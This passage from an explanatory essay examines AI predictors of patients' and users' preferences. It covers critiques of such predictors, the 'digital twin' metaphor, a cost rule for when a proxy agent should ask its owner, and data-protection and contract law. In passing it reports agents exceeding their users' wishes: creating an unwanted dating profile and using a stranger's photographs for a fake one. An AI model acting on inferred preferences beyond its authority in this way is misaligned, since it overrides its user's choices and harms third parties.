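Starke criticised the P4 before he helped build a predictor. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), he and Jox argue that a decision can match a patient's wishes by chance, so accuracy alone can't amount to respect for the patient's autonomy. On their view, respect means understanding the patient's reasons and applying them, which takes a relationship with the patient. Respect must also come from another autonomous person, so no improvement in the software would be enough.

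Earp and colleagues reply that the demand for understanding holds the program to a higher standard than people. If Grandpa told his daughter that he would refuse treatment in a long coma, she can report this faithfully without knowing why he felt that way, and few people would say she had failed to respect him. This answers the demand well, but the daughter is repeating what Grandpa told her, while a P4 would often have to predict a preference he never stated.

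Starke and Jox also doubt that people would stay in charge. Once a predictor has proved more accurate than relatives, they argue, no surrogate will feel free to overrule it, so in practice the program will decide. The Singapore workshops give this worry some support. In nine of the 19 cases where the agent contradicted participants' choices about their own lives, the participants changed their minds and agreed with it. A surrogate, who has to guess at someone else's wishes, might defer even more readily.

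*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma. If the patient wrote something relevant, the family should read it for themselves, because fine-tuning mixes the patient's words into the model and loses when they were written, to whom, and whether the patient was joking. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model answers with what people in general tend to say, perhaps in the patient's own style, and the family can't tell this from an answer based on the patient's own words.

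Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant passages in a patient's messages and records, sort them into those for and against a treatment, and quote them with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its prediction by citing, for example, an email in which a patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Marchegiani could answer that the family would then need only the email, not the prediction.

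The dilemma leaves out evidence that is relevant only in combination. A person's answers to other questions can help predict an answer they never gave, as the simple regression on survey records showed. So the P4 could be accurate even when no single message shows what the patient would want. Marchegiani would reply that such a prediction relies on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own values. This is an objection to using the prediction to justify a decision, so better accuracy wouldn't remove it.

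A search tool could show Ruth her scattered complaints about noise before 9 a.m., and she could say whether they still apply. It would find nothing useful about parrots, and she would know that it had found nothing. But it can't discover a preference she has never expressed, which is what the makers of simulated conversations hope to do.

Patients may also care how others reach a decision about them. The philosopher Mainz raised this objection to the earlier predictors, and it also applies to the P4, because someone might object to an inference from their social media posts even if it were correct. In response, Earp and colleagues would make the P4 voluntary and let people choose the data it uses. They also like other researchers' suggestion that the P4 draft a living will while the person is still well enough to correct it. The person would then have stated the preference, and nobody would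 have to act on an inference alone. It would still be safer to ask for the person's own answers before showing them the draft.

### Calling the program a twin

Earp and colleagues describe the P4 as a kind of "digital psychological twin". In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) think the term is an overstatement. In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical system that continuously receives data from that system. A car's dashboard counts because it updates from sensors, but a detailed 3D model that never changes does not. Engineers can measure how well the model matches the machine, and nobody confuses the two.

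Annoni and colleagues consider three things that "twin" might mean when the original is a person:

- The program's output is so similar that people who know the person can't reliably tell which is which.
- The program also has the information behind the person's identity, and acts consistently at work, with family and among friends.
- The program also has experiences like the person's own.

They argue that current systems satisfy none of the three meanings. For the first, they cite an experiment in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a model fine-tuned on his writings answered the same ten questions. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his answers from the model's. The experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion, because it tested only one philosopher and an old model. In the Personal Imitation Game, by contrast, friends who chatted with an author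 and his AI impersonator did no better than chance at telling them apart. The other two meanings require much more than a flatmate service needs.

Annoni and colleagues also ask which version of a person the twin should match, since a trained model stays fixed as the person changes. Developers can update a persona card, but only if they learn about the change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways.

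The greater danger of the word "twin" is that it makes permission seem unnecessary. If a service tells Ruth that her twin accepted a room, it sounds almost as though she accepted it herself. But identical human twins can't sign contracts or consent to surgery for each other just because they are alike. A program would still need Ruth's permission to act for her, even if it passed every test of similarity.

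*From AI SIM to AI twinning* (2026) discusses another name, "AI SIM", short for a simulation of an individual mind, and proposes a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. The Singapore team now calls its P4 a "co-pilot" that helps people apply their values to a decision, which is a more modest role than deciding for them.

### When a proxy should ask

Doctors consider using preference predictors because an unconscious patient can't answer questions. Ruth can answer, so her proxy needs another reason to guess instead of asking her. The usual reason is that answering takes time and attention.

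A simple rule weighs these costs. Let p be the chance that the proxy's guess is right, L the owner's loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the owner would answer correctly, the proxy should act without asking only if

(1 − p) × L < c

Suppose a shopping agent is thinking of buying its owner a pair of earphones that can't go back to the shop, and interrupting the owner costs the equivalent of $2:

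| Chance that the guess is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50 | $5.00 | Ask |
| 90% | $10 | $1.00 | Act |
| 97% | $50 | $1.50 | Act |
| 70% | $50 | $15.00 | Ask |

The last two rows show how much overconfidence can cost. They use the figures from the four simulated conversations whose agreement seemed to justify 97% confidence, although the material behind them supported only 70%. An agent that believed the 97% figure would buy the earphones to save its owner a $2 interruption, but buying them would lose the owner $15 on average.

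To act on an inferred preference without asking, an agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss if the inference is wrong. If asking costs $2, the agent needs 80% confidence when a mistake would cost $10, 96% when it would cost $50, and 99.8% when it would cost $1,000. When a mistake would be expensive, even a small error in the agent's confidence can therefore change the decision.

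A model's tone is no guide to p. Earp and colleagues warn that language models can sound very confident however uncertain the prediction is, and they want a P4 to calculate and report its uncertainty. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4's average reported confidence was about 79 out of 100 after seeing either three or five choices, close to its actual accuracy of 78% and 80%, respectively. But a model that reported 79 every time would match its accuracy just as closely, and applying the rule requires knowing which particular guesses are doubtful.

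The developer could check the agent's accuracy by having the owner answer some questions before seeing the agent's guesses. For the $50 purchase, the agent would have to be right about 75 times in a row before the owner could be 95% confident that it was right more than 96% of the time. Few people would answer that many questions about earphones. A company could pool results from many users, but the pooled figure would overstate the agent's accuracy for anyone with unusual tastes.

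The rule also assumes that the owner loses nothing when the agent guesses correctly. Luo might have minded the dating profile even if it had described him well, because he wanted to decide for himself whether to have one. If d is what the owner loses by not being asked, the condition becomes

(1 − p) × L + d < c

When d is larger than c, the agent should ask even if it is certain to be right. For Ruth, d might be close to zero for the brand of washing-up liquid and very large for the person she lives with. Better prediction doesn't change this, so she has to tell the proxy which decisions she wants to keep. For example, she could let it buy household goods costing up to £10 and book viewings that she can cancel, but never let it accept a flatmate.

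Asking can also do more harm than it seems to. A good candidate may take another room while Ruth is asleep, so c should include the chance of losing him. The proxy could often reduce that risk by taking a step Ruth can undo, such as asking him to hold the offer until morning.

The formula leaves out losses to other people. Using June Chong's photographs caused the owner of the fake profile no loss and probably brought in matches, so an agent that counted only its owner's gains and losses would have had no reason to ask her.

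### What the law says

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers inferred preferences as well as stated ones. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and its examples include predicting personal preferences and interests. The UK kept this definition when it left the EU. A flatmate service that infers from Ruth's messages that she is lonely is therefore profiling her, even if she never said so, and it needs a legal basis. Article 22 of the EU regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

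Some inferences get stronger protection. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing information that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR forbids unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put certain people's declarations of interests online, including declarations that named a husband, wife or partner. By the same reasoning, a proxy service would need to be careful with a persona card that lets others infer Ruth's health or religion.

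U.S. contract law already allows deals between programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person or company the contract would bind.

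Neither law requires the agent's guess to be accurate. An owner could be bound by a purchase they never wanted, or lose a deal they did want because the agent had no authority to make it. The hard cases are those like Luo's, in which an agent given a broad instruction does something its user didn't foresee. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to establish whether an agent misbehaved because it was poorly designed or because its user told it to.
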